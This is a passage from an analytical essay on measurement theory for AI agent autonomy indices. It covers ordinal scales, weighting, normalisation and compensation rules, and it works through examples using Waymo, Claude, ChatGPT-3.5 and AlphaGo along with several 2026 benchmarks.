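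The median and the minimum both pass the test, but they rank the agents differently. Waymo ranks higher by the median because its one low rating doesn't affect the result. Claude ranks higher by the minimum, which depends only on each agent's lowest rating. Measurement theory can rule out a statistic for an ordinal scale, but it gives no basis for choosing between two that pass.

With an even number of dimensions, the median is usually the average of the two middle ratings. ChatGPT-3.5's middle ratings are 2 and 3, and a median of 2.5 makes sense only if there is a point halfway between those levels. A builder can avoid the problem by always taking the lower of the two ratings.

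Both statistics also assume that the dimensions share one scale. To find Waymo's minimum, we have to treat its generality of 2 as lower than its autonomy of 4, which compares the breadth of an agent's skills with its freedom from control. If the scales are unrelated, we can renumber only generality, from 10 to 15. Waymo's profile becomes (4, 4, 4, 12) and Claude's (3, 3, 4, 13), and Waymo now has the higher minimum, 4 to 3. If we also number goal complexity from 10 to 15, the usual medians tie at 8.

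Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording suggests that the dimensions don't share a scale. They call level 2 "partial" for autonomy, "low" for goal complexity, "intermediate" for ChatGPT-3.5's efficacy and "medium" for Waymo's generality. They describe level 3 as intermediate for autonomy but high for Claude's generality. Anyone who wanted to use the minimum as the combined score would first have to redefine the levels so that a 3 meant something similar on every dimension.

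### The dispute over averaging ordinal data

Psychologists and statisticians have argued about Stevens's rule for decades, mostly because researchers routinely average questionnaire answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", even though the rule forbids it.

The psychologist Frederic Lord argued against the rule with a story in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a machine, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician offers to calculate means to test whether numbers that low could have come out by chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way wherever the numbers came from, and he uses it to settle the complaint.

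*S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens's question about whether the mean of a team's shirt numbers gives information about the players or only about the numerals. The complaint in Lord's story is about the numerals, because it concerns whether someone tampered with the machine, so the mean is the right tool. It would be useless for finding out which team plays better. Similarly, averaging levels could show that one of Cihon and colleagues' three raters gives higher numbers than the others, but it doesn't follow that an average can show which agent is more autonomous.

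Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the scale type of data depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked it against her ticket, which treats it as a label, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, with number 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

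This argument also applies to agents, but it requires more of the builder. The guests could use 126 as a count because they knew how the organisers had handed out the tickets. Similar knowledge could justify averaging autonomy levels. For example, if each step up removed the same number of human interventions per task, the levels would work as an interval scale for predicting interventions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't give this information, and neither do SAE International's definitions.

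Averaging also has a practical defence. The gaps between answers on a questionnaire are probably not wildly unequal, and with many questions and respondents the errors from treating them as equal may largely cancel out. In *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) tested how safe averaging is. They first looked at articles mentioning Likert scales (agree-disagree questions) in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as if they were on an interval scale.

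Liddell and Kruschke compared that practice with an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each answer reflects a continuous opinion and that fixed thresholds divide the opinions into categories. They used simulated data, where they knew the true averages, and viewers' star ratings of 36 films. The usual analysis sometimes found differences that did not exist, sometimes missed real ones, and sometimes reversed the order of two groups.

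An example with invented numbers shows how all three errors can arise. Suppose viewers' opinions of a film are normally distributed, and a viewer gives one star for an opinion below 1.5, two stars up to 2.5, three up to 3.5, four up to 4.5 and five above that. Opinions of film A have a standard deviation of 1, and opinions of film B, which divides viewers more, have a standard deviation of 2. Film A's true average opinion is 4.5, which produces an average rating of 4.32 stars.

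| Film B's true average opinion | Film B's average stars | Error when we compare it with film A (4.5, 4.32 stars) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.97 | False alarm: equal opinions, different stars |
| 5.2 | 4.32 | Miss: B is better liked, equal stars |
| 5.0 | 4.23 | Reversal: B is better liked, fewer stars |

The errors in this example come from the five-star limit. Unequal gaps can't cause them because the thresholds are equally spaced. An enthusiast whose opinion is 8 can give no more than five stars, and film B has more such enthusiasts, so the limit lowers its average more.

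Much of Liddell and Kruschke's analysis does not apply to a composite index, because they compared groups of respondents whose opinions varied, whereas an agent's profile usually has one rating per dimension. Their remedy doesn't transfer easily either, since four numbers are too few to estimate thresholds. It might work for a larger set of agents scored by several raters, though the estimated gaps between levels would depend on the assumption that the underlying quantity is normally distributed.

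Most important for agents, averaging several ordinal items did not solve the problem. An index averages such items by design, so its builder cannot count on extra dimensions to cancel out the errors. The practical defence of averaging is also weakest where a ranking is most in doubt. Claude leads AlphaGo by six points, but that pair can be ranked by dominance without an average. Ranking Claude and Waymo does require the average, and they are only one point apart, so a moderately unequal gap between levels is enough to change the result.

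### Measuring the gaps between levels

The levels are ordinal because nobody has measured the gaps between them, but measuring them may be possible. In 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that psychological attributes could not be measured scientifically, because we cannot lay two sensations end to end as we can two rods. *Representational Measurement Theory* accepts that the classical models of physical measurement mostly don't suit psychology, but rejects the conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (Luce and Tukey, 1964) gives a method that avoids the problem by measuring the gaps on one dimension against another dimension.

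Suppose a panel ranks agents overall, and the agents differ only in autonomy and efficacy. The panel judges that an agent at (3, 1), with autonomy 3 and efficacy 1, ties with an agent at (2, 2). Raising autonomy from 2 to 3 therefore makes up for lowering efficacy from 2 to 1. If the panel also judges that (4, 1) ties with (3, 2), raising autonomy from 3 to 4 makes up for the same loss of efficacy. The panel's judgments are then evidence that the two autonomy steps are equal. If the panel instead ranks (4, 1) above (3, 2), the step from 3 to 4 is larger.

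This works only if the panel's judgements fit together as sums would. The theory expresses this as cancellation conditions, so called because each resembles cancelling the same term from both sides of an inequality:

- Single cancellation requires that the order on one dimension does not depend on the level of the other. If autonomy 3 ranks above autonomy 2 when both agents have efficacy 1, it must also do so when both have efficacy 5.
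- Double cancellation requires that trade-offs add up. If (3, 2) ranks above (2, 3), the upper autonomy step outweighs the upper efficacy step. If (2, 1) ranks above (1, 2), the lower autonomy step outweighs the lower efficacy step. Both autonomy steps together must then outweigh both efficacy steps, so (3, 1) must rank above (1, 3).

Two more technical conditions require that a step on one dimension can always be matched by some step on the other, and that no step is infinitely larger than another. No finite set of judgements can test these conditions directly.

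In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grid, an agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment, while the score of an agent with constrained impact depends on the environment. This breaks single cancellation, so no set of numbers for impact and environment can reproduce the whole grid by addition. Multiplication puts every cell in the right order if observation only, constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 0, 1, 2 and 4, and simulated, mediated and physical environments count as 1, 2 and 4. Addition also works without the observation-only row, but only because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel filled in the cells that way, and a panel judging real agents might not agree with them.

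Panel judgements would take a lot of work to collect. Two dimensions with six levels each have 36 combinations and 400 instances of double cancellation to check, and four such dimensions have 1,296 possible profiles. The conditions also make no allowance for error, but people who rate agents disagree with one another, as Cihon and colleagues' raters did. Statisticians have since developed versions of the tests that allow for error, but psychologists have made little use of the method.

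A more basic difficulty is that the panel must be willing to rank every combination. Conjoint measurement turns a complete and consistent ranking into numbers, so it cannot produce a ranking if a panel member thinks that Claude and Waymo are incomparable and refuses to rank them. It could still help a panel that finds it easy to compare agents on two dimensions but hard to weigh four at once. The panel could make the easy comparisons, check them for consistency and use the resulting numbers on the hard cases. If the judgements were consistent, the totals would be meaningful, because the only admissible changes would be adding a constant to all of one dimension's ratings and multiplying every rating by the same positive number. Neither can change which total is higher.

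### Replacing levels with counts and durations

Another way to get a scale with known gaps is to measure a quantity instead of assigning levels. Anthropic's figures for how long Claude Code works before it stops are durations, which form a ratio scale. The 99.9th percentile is more than 60 times the median, whether we count in seconds, minutes or hours.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest similar replacements for two of their dimensions. They propose estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks an agent can complete, compared with the effort those tasks take a person. For impact, they mention "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. They divide it at 0.33 and 0.67 into constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact. Agents at 0.32 and 0.34 therefore get different levels, while agents at 0.34 and 0.66 get the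 same one. Reporting the underlying number would avoid this, if someone could calculate it for a real agent.

A count or duration can measure something other than what the level described. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* makes this objection to time horizons, METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete. A time horizon measures how much a system can do once someone has instructed it, and a system with a long one may never start anything on its own. Counting an agent's actions per approval requires deciding what counts as one action, which is the question Cihon and colleagues raise about searches and mouse clicks. The number of hours an agent works unattended is on a ratio scale, but autonomy might not grow in proportion to it, because the tenth hour may add much less than the first.

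Even if each dimension has a good scale, their sum may not be meaningful. Suppose agent A works unattended for 3 hours at a time and starts 4 tasks a week by itself, while agent B works for 1 hour and starts 8 tasks. Adding the figures puts B ahead by 9 to 7, but if we measure the time in minutes, A is ahead by 184 to 68. To add them, somebody has to decide how many self-started tasks are worth one hour of unattended work. Multiplying the figures puts A ahead in both cases, by 12 to 8 or by 720 to 480, because a change of unit multiplies both products by the same factor. But multiplying also fixes how the dimensions trade off, since doubling the unattended time always makes up for halving the number of self-started tasks.

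## Where do the weights come from, and how much do they change the ranking?

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one dimension makes up for a loss in the other. Choosing weights therefore means deciding, for example, how many self-started tasks are worth an hour of unattended work. If autonomy has a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1, an agent that loses one level of autonomy needs two more levels of generality to return to the same total.

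Most people read weights as statements of importance instead. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that index builders also assign and publish weights in this sense. In one common method, each expert divides 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to the important ones. But the sum uses only the rate at which one variable makes up for another, and a regulator can be sure that autonomy is the most important thing about an agent without knowing how many levels of generality would make up for one level of autonomy.

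### Normalisation changes the exchange rate

A weight multiplies a normalised rating, so its meaning depends on the normalisation. Suppose an index gives equal weights to autonomy, rated from 1 to 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and efficacy, rated from 0 to 5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. When both ratings are normalised to run from 0 to 1, one level of autonomy counts for 0.25 and one level of efficacy for 0.2, so one level of autonomy counts as much as 1.25 levels of efficacy.

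The effect is larger if the builder sets the ends of each scale to the lowest and highest values among the agents on the list. Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, autonomy runs from 2 to 4, efficacy runs from 1 to 4, and goal complexity and generality each have a difference of two levels between the lowest and highest values. One level of efficacy then counts for a third of a point, and one level of any other dimension counts for half a point. With equal weights, Waymo totals 3.5 and Claude 3.17.

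Adding an invented monitoring program that only observes, with the profile (0, 0, 2, 2), makes the autonomy and efficacy scores in the set run from 0 to 4. One level on either then counts for a quarter, while a level of generality still counts for a half. Claude and Waymo now tie at 3.5, although their ratings and the weights have not changed. Rescaling by the ends of the scale, 0 and 5, avoids this problem.

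The main alternative is standardisation, which subtracts a dimension's average from each rating and divides the result by the dimension's standard deviation. This also makes the exchange rate between dimensions depend on which agents are on the list. Paruolo and colleagues note that standardisation makes an index hard to compare from year to year if the averages and spreads change.

### An autonomy score with adjustable weights

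*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a July 2026 paper on supply chains, replaces levels with two rates. The initiative rate is the share of an agent's tasks that it generated itself. The consultation rate is the share of tasks on which it asked an outside party, usually its user, for information or approval. The score is

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate),

where neither weight is negative and the two add up to 1. Both rates are proportions of counted tasks, so the unequal spacing of levels is not a problem here. How finely the agent divides its work does matter. Suppose an agent receives three tasks, creates three more and consults its user on three of the six. Both terms are 0.5, and so is the score. If it splits each task it created into three smaller ones and still consults on three, it has created 9 of 12 tasks and consulted on a quarter of them. The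 score rises to 0.75 under any weights, for the same work.

The framework's three forms of interaction are delegation, consultation and collaboration. The formula omits collaboration, in which the agent and somebody else plan or carry out a task together, and the researchers leave it as a possible extension. An agent that did every task jointly with a person, but created the tasks itself and never formally asked for anything, would get the maximum score of 1.

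The researchers leave the weights to the user. They suggest more weight on initiative where independent task generation matters, and more on consultation in safety-critical or heavily regulated settings. This choice can decide which agent ranks as more autonomous. Suppose agent A creates 90% of its own tasks but consults on 60% of them, while agent B creates only 30% but consults on 10%. A ranks higher if initiative gets much more weight than consultation, and B ranks higher if those weights are swapped.

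- A's score is 0.9w₁ + 0.4(1 − w₁) = 0.4 + 0.5w₁.
- B's score is 0.3w₁ + 0.9(1 − w₁) = 0.9 − 0.6w₁.

The scores are equal when 1.1w₁ = 0.5, or w₁ ≈ 0.45. With equal weights, A leads by 0.65 to 0.60, and with w₁ = 0.4, B leads by 0.66 to 0.60. This threshold is easier to judge as an exchange rate between the two dimensions. A is 60 points ahead on initiative and 50 points behind on consultation, so A ranks as more autonomous only if a point of initiative is worth more than five-sixths of a point of consultation.

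The researchers also want the score to allow comparisons across systems and software frameworks. That works only if everyone uses the same weights. If a hospital and a warehouse each chose weights for their own circumstances, they could publish different scores for the same agent doing the same things.

### The beer game experiment

The researchers tested the score in the beer distribution game, a standard supply chain simulation. A factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each order beer from the company above them, and an order takes at least four weeks to arrive. Companies pay €1 for each unit they hold in stock and €2 for each unit they owe a customer. Agents built on a language model ran all four companies for ten simulated weeks.

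Five versions of the prompt, based on Feng and colleagues' levels, told the agent how much to involve its user. The researchers varied the prompt at one company at a time and kept the other companies at level 3. They ran each of the five prompts 12 times at each of the four companies, for a total of 240 runs. The user was a simple function that approved every request.

Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83. The agents mostly scored high, even with prompts meant to keep the user in charge. The researchers then fitted a straight line for each company to see how its cost changed with its score.

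| Company | Average cost | Change in cost for a rise of 1 in the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this steep if cost and score were unrelated. Only the distributor's and retailer's slopes have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a regression on all the runs together, the slope rises by about €110 with each step from factory to retailer (p = 0.015). The researchers conclude that autonomy lowers costs upstream and raises them downstream, and that it is distinct from capability.

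They also suggest that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight, but the experiment did not test whether oversight helps. The simulated user gave the same answer to every request, so consulting it could not have improved a decision.

The paper's text does not state which values of w₁ and w₂ produced the scores in the table. The score measures only initiative when w₁ = 1 and only how rarely the agent consults when w₁ = 0. Without the weights, a reader can't tell whether the retailer's extra cost comes from agents that create more tasks, agents that consult less, or both.

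### Equal weights as a default

Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, proposes an Autonomy Index that does fix its weights. It applies to whole infrastructures, such as power grids, rather than single agents, and averages four components that each run from 0 to 1:

Autonomy Index = (D + E + R + M) ÷ 4

D is the share of operational decisions that the system carries out without a human override, E is how far it executes its own decisions, R is how well it adapts in real time, and M is its capacity to modify its own model. Nogay gives no reason for weighting the four components equally, although he explains why he multiplies the three components of another index in the same paper.

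With equal weights, a system that cannot modify itself but is fully autonomous in every other respect scores 0.75. A system that can modify itself, executes everything and adapts perfectly also scores 0.75 if a human overrides its every decision. Nogay gives finance and manufacturing 0.80 each, values he calls illustrative, but does not publish the component ratings, so nobody can check whether the two would still tie under other weights.

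*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and other embodied agents, defends equal weighting as a "neutral default" that favours no dimension in advance. But equal weights still treat a point on one dimension as worth a point on any other, and their effect depends on how the builder divides up the subject. If a builder splits autonomy into freedom from approval and freedom from monitoring, autonomy counts twice as much as before relative to the other dimensions. The benchmark has 18 metrics in four families, with equal weights for the families and equal weights within each one. Since 18 does not divide evenly by four, some metrics must count for more than others.

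### Experts, statistics and surveys

Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being and Deprivation*, argue that weights reflect value judgements about what well-being is, because they help set the trade-offs between its dimensions. In their 2013 survey, *Weights in multidimensional indices of wellbeing*, they sort eight ways of setting weights into data-driven, normative and hybrid approaches. Anyone combining dimensions of autonomy faces the same choice between deriving the weights from the ratings and asking people for them.

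Asking experts for weights makes the value judgement visible, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. Researchers asked 20 experts to weight the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index twice, once by distributing tokens among the indicators and once by comparing them in pairs. In most cases an expert's two answers disagreed. It would be better to ask a panel on autonomy about exchange rates, such as how many levels of generality make up for one level of autonomy. Conjoint measurement can infer these rates from which whole profiles the panel judges equal, without asking for a number.

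Weights can come from stated-preference surveys of the people affected, who usually choose between hypothetical scenarios. ODI's *Incorporating people's values in development* outlines six such methods for well-being and warns that they may give different results.

Principal component analysis derives the weights from the ratings alone. It finds the weighted sum that varies most across agents, so a dimension whose ratings correlate with the others gets a high weight. Applied to the four profiles after standardisation, it gives efficacy and goal complexity about a third of the weight each, and autonomy and generality about 17 or 18% each. Autonomy gets a low weight because its ratings correlate less with the others, which doesn't make it less important. Four systems are also far too few for a serious analysis. Paruolo and colleagues report that the Product Market Regulation Index used this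 method and later moved to a simpler one, and they say such weights are hard to interpret and explain.

The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each agent the weights that maximize its score, which is its weighted total divided by the highest total any agent gets under the same weights. Waymo scores 1 with all the weight on autonomy. Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 tie on generality, and both score 1 with all the weight there. AlphaGo does best with all the weight on autonomy, where its 3 against Waymo's 4 gives it 0.75. Three of the four systems share first place, a common result when the builder sets no limits on the weights.

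The method was designed for comparing countries that want high scores. When the score measures autonomy, it is less clear who should get the benefit of the doubt. Rating every agent by its highest-scoring dimension could suit a cautious regulator, while a developer hoping for lighter rules would prefer the weights that make its agent look least autonomous.

### How many weightings give the same ranking?

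Anyone who distrusts all of these sources can instead calculate how often the ranking would change if every set of four non-negative weights that add up to 1 were equally likely. These weightings fill a tetrahedron. At each corner one dimension has all the weight, and along each edge two dimensions share it.

ChatGPT-3.5 is one level ahead of Waymo on generality, but two behind on autonomy, two behind on efficacy and one behind on goal complexity. It has the higher total when

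generality weight > 2 × autonomy weight + 2 × efficacy weight + goal complexity weight.

ChatGPT-3.5 leads when all the weight is on generality. If weight moves from generality to autonomy alone, ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo tie when autonomy's weight reaches 1/3. The tie also comes at 1/3 if the weight moves to efficacy instead, and at 1/2 if it moves to goal complexity. ChatGPT-3.5 therefore leads in a small tetrahedron at the generality corner, whose edges from that corner are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2 as long as those of the full tetrahedron. This region fills 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18 of the volume, and Waymo leads in the other 17/18.

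The same method works for the other incomparable pairs:

- Claude is one level ahead of Waymo on generality, one behind on autonomy, one behind on efficacy and level on goal complexity. Its fractions are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so it leads in 1/4 of weightings and Waymo in 3/4.
- AlphaGo is one level ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, one behind on efficacy, one behind on goal complexity and two behind on generality. Its fractions are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, so it leads in 1/12 of weightings.

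ChatGPT-3.5 ranks above Waymo only under weights that also put Claude above Waymo, and AlphaGo ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 only under weights that put Waymo above Claude. These shares therefore also give the share of weights that produces each complete ranking.

| Ranking, highest first | Share of weightings |
|---|---|
| Waymo, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo | 24/36 |
| Claude, Waymo, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo | 7/36 |
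| Waymo, Claude, AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 | 3/36 |
| Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, Waymo, AlphaGo | 2/36 |
| Claude, Waymo, AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 | 0 |

The equal-weight ranking holds in two-thirds of weightings. When each of the five rankings counted once, Claude ranked above Waymo with a share of 0.6, but here its share is 0.25. The shares differ because the second depends on how far apart the ratings are, and therefore on how the levels are spaced. If we renumber the levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, Claude's lead on generality grows to three points, its fractions become 3/4, 3/4 and 1, and it leads in 9/16 of weightings.

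Treating all weightings as equally likely is also a judgement, since few people would put 90% of the weight on one dimension. If every dimension must get at least 1/8 of the weight, which is half its equal share, Claude leads Waymo in only about 11% of weightings and ChatGPT-3.5 never does. Waymo's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 therefore holds for anyone who accepts the equal spacing and thinks all four dimensions matter. Its lead over Claude is fairly robust to changes in the weights, but much less robust to changes in the spacing.

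If one agent dominates another, it has the higher total under any positive weights. Once the numbers for the levels are fixed, an agent that leads under all positive weights must also dominate. The gap between two totals is linear in the weights, so it is largest and smallest when one dimension has all the weight. An agent that is lower on even one dimension therefore loses when nearly all the weight is on that dimension.

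*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) tests how faithfully coding agents turn design documents into games. It scores each agent by inspecting the source code, replaying set inputs and playtesting adaptively, and gives the three methods equal weight. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra rank first, second and third under every possible weighting. If each method keeps at least half of its default weight, 34 of the 36 pairs of agents also stay in the same order.

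Weights also make little difference to the ranking in *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run an online shop. Its default weights are 0.7 for business results, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity. The top four models and the bottom one keep their ranks under all three weightings its developers tried, and only two models with close scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, swap places.

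In both benchmarks the components mostly rank models similarly, but they don't in *AgentPulse* (2026), an index of deployed agents whose components include benchmark performance, adoption and user sentiment. For 11 agents with results on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, a ranking by benchmark performance alone has a correlation of 0.95 with those results, while the full index has a correlation of 0.03. The strongest agents are often closed-source products whose adoption outsiders can't observe, while the most widely adopted ones have moderate benchmark scores. The weights in this index therefore determine what kind of agent ranks highest. Autonomy profiles that differ in kind, such as Waymo's and Claude's, seem closer to this case.

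### Stated weights and effective weights

A dimension can have a large weight and almost no influence on the ranking if the agents hardly differ on it. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications explain 78% of the variance in the totals, and teaching and administration 11% each.

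Standardising the scores removes the difference in variance but not the effect of correlation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is related to publications, teaching and administration each explain about 66% of the variation in the totals, and publications explain only 23%. These figures overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the formula weights them equally.

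Psychometricians measure this influence with effective weights. The effective weight of a dimension is the covariance between its weighted rating and the total, divided by the variance of the total. With equal weights, the four systems' totals of 7, 10, 13 and 14 average 11, and their autonomy ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 4 average 3. Multiplying each system's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 for autonomy. The same calculation gives 12 for efficacy, 9 for goal complexity and 5 for generality, so the four dimensions add up to 30.

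| Dimension | Stated weight | Effective weight | Squared correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 25% | 13% | 0.27 |
| Efficacy | 25% | 40% | 0.96 |
| Goal complexity | 25% | 30% | 0.98 |
| Generality | 25% | 17% | 0.30 |

Autonomy has the least influence on the totals. An autonomy index made of these totals would mostly rank the systems by efficacy and goal complexity. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that equals the squared correlation when the relationship is linear, because effective weights can be negative. Autonomy also comes last on that measure.

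We can do the same calculation for *StoreBench* because its published totals under three weightings let us solve for the three components. All seven models have a continuity score of 1, within rounding, so continuity has an effective weight of about zero, although its stated weight is 10%. Business results have an effective weight of about 87% (stated 70%), and reliability has about 13% (stated 20%).

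Changing the weights does not always correct a mismatch between a variable's stated importance and its actual importance. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In most cases, because of correlations between the variables, no set of non-negative weights would give each variable its stated importance.

Effective weights describe a group of agents, though, so they change when the group does. If an eighth model on *StoreBench* kept crashing, continuity would start to affect the ranking. The exchange rate would stay the same, and raising an agent's autonomy by one level would still add one point to its total. A regulator who compares each agent's total with a fixed threshold needs to get the exchange rates right. Someone who publishes a league table should also report the effective weights, because they show how much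 each dimension affects the ranking.

### Dawes's defence of equal weights

The best-known argument for equal weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He called a weighted sum "proper" if a statistical procedure chose its weights to predict an outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if the weights came from anywhere else, including intuition or a decision to make them all equal. He found that equally weighted sums generally predicted better than expert judges. They could even beat regression weights at predicting how well graduate students would do, when he tested both on new cases. One of his examples predicted how happy a marriage was by subtracting how often the couple argued from how often they made love.

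Equal weights work for two reasons. First, weights estimated from a small sample partly fit its noise, while equal weights avoid this because they aren't estimated from the sample. Second, when the predictors tend to rise and fall together, equal weights put the cases in nearly the same order as other positive weights would. The second reason is why the order of the models in *StoreBench* barely changes.

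Dawes's argument applies only when there is an outcome to predict, because he judged formulas by how closely they predicted something he could check later, such as students' grades. Each predictor must also be scored so that a higher value goes with more of the outcome, whatever the other values are. His marriage formula subtracts arguments because he knew that more arguments went with less happiness.

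Neither Nogay's index nor a total of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four ratings has such an outcome. If the aim is to describe how autonomous an agent is, there is nothing to compare the weights with, and Dawes's evidence doesn't apply. The direction of a dimension's effect is also uncertain. More generality might mean more accidents, because the agent meets situations nobody planned for, or fewer, because it copes with them better.

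The beer game did have an outcome, cost, but the autonomy score's relation to it had opposite signs for the distributor and the retailer. One formula could not use that score to predict cost for both companies without accounting for their place in the supply chain. Records of harm might suit Dawes's method better. If a regulator had counts of incidents per thousand tasks and found that more initiative and fewer consultations both went with more incidents, equal weights would be a sensible place to start.

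## Should a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another?

Compensation is the degree to which a high rating on one dimension makes up for a low rating on another. In the equal-weight total, compensation is complete. If Waymo's generality dropped from 2 to 1, one extra level of autonomy would bring its total back to 14. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes the arithmetic mean as having "perfect (and constant) substitutability". A regulator who looks for the right trade-off rate between two dimensions has already assumed that the same rate holds however low a rating falls.

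Letting a high score on one dimension fully make up for a low score on another can give absurd results. *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2019) repeats an example from the economist Giuseppe Munda, in which a sustainability index lets clean air make up for a loss of drinkable water. Similarly, being able to read many kinds of file does not obviously make a program that only reads files a highly autonomous agent.

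### From the average to the minimum

Three kinds of mean allow different amounts of compensation. For four equally weighted ratings they are:

- arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) ÷ 4
- geometric mean = the fourth root of x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄
- harmonic mean = 4 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ + 1/x₄)

Suppose again that Waymo's generality falls from 2 to 1. The geometric mean depends on the product of the ratings, which was 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128. Even if autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity all rise to 5, the top of the scale, the product is only 125, so they cannot fully make up for the lost level. With the same increases, the harmonic mean falls further, from 3.2 to 2.5. UNHCR's *Aggregation and weighting* says the harmonic mean provides very little compensation, since only a region that does well on almost every indicator can score high. Using the lowest rating as the score allows no compensation.

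| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3.5 | 3.36 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3.2 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 2.4 | 2 |
| AlphaGo | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1 |

Waymo scores higher than Claude on the arithmetic and geometric means, ties on the harmonic mean and scores lower on the minimum. The ratings and weights are the same in every column, so the order reverses only because the rule changes. Waymo also ties with ChatGPT-3.5 on the minimum.

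These rules all belong to the family of power means, which *A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2024) uses as its starting point. To get the power mean of order p, we raise each rating to the power p, average the results and take the p-th root. Order 1 gives the arithmetic mean and order −1 the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Waymo scores higher than Claude when p is above −1 and lower when p is below −1. Ranking the two systems with a power mean therefore requires choosing a value of p, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions don't help with that choice.

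The tie at −1 also depends on where the numbering starts. If we subtract 1 from every rating, the harmonic mean puts Claude ahead, 2.18 to 2. If we add 1, Waymo leads, 4.29 to 4.21.

Mariani and colleagues keep a mean but adjust it for how uneven the ratings are. With the arithmetic mean, they subtract the ratings' variance divided by their mean. This lowers Waymo from 3.5 to 3.29 and Claude from 3.25 to 3.19, so Waymo still scores higher but most of the gap disappears. For phenomena where a higher indicator means a worse outcome, they add the adjustment instead, which would give Waymo 3.71 and Claude 3.31.

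That change of sign matters more for autonomy than for most things that composite indices measure. In a well-being index, low ratings are the concern, so a rule that limits compensation is the cautious choice. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019) note in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* that this is one reason the Human Development Index moved to a geometric mean. A regulator of AI agents usually worries about high ratings. An agent rated 5 and 1 on two dimensions gets a geometric mean of 2.24, below the 3 of an agent rated 3 and 3, so limiting compensation makes the lopsided agent look safer. That is right only if the dimension rated 1 holds the other one back. A regulator who thinks that any single high rating is dangerous would take the maximum, on which Waymo and Claude tie at 4.

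### Counting and voting

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a way to measure poverty without averaging across dimensions. They set a threshold for each dimension and call a household poor if it falls short on at least a chosen number of them. A regulator of AI agents could instead count the dimensions on which an agent reaches a chosen level.

| Threshold on every dimension | Waymo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
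|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the dimensions on which a system reaches a threshold uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them changes nothing as long as each threshold stays attached to the same description. It still allows compensation, because passing on one dimension fully makes up for failing on another. But exceeding a threshold adds nothing, so at the level 3 threshold Waymo's three ratings of 4 count no more than ratings of 3 would. The ranking depends on the threshold, with Claude leading at level 3 and Waymo at level 4. A regulator can at least defend a threshold in words, for example by arguing that oversight should tighten once a system relies on a person only for critical decisions.

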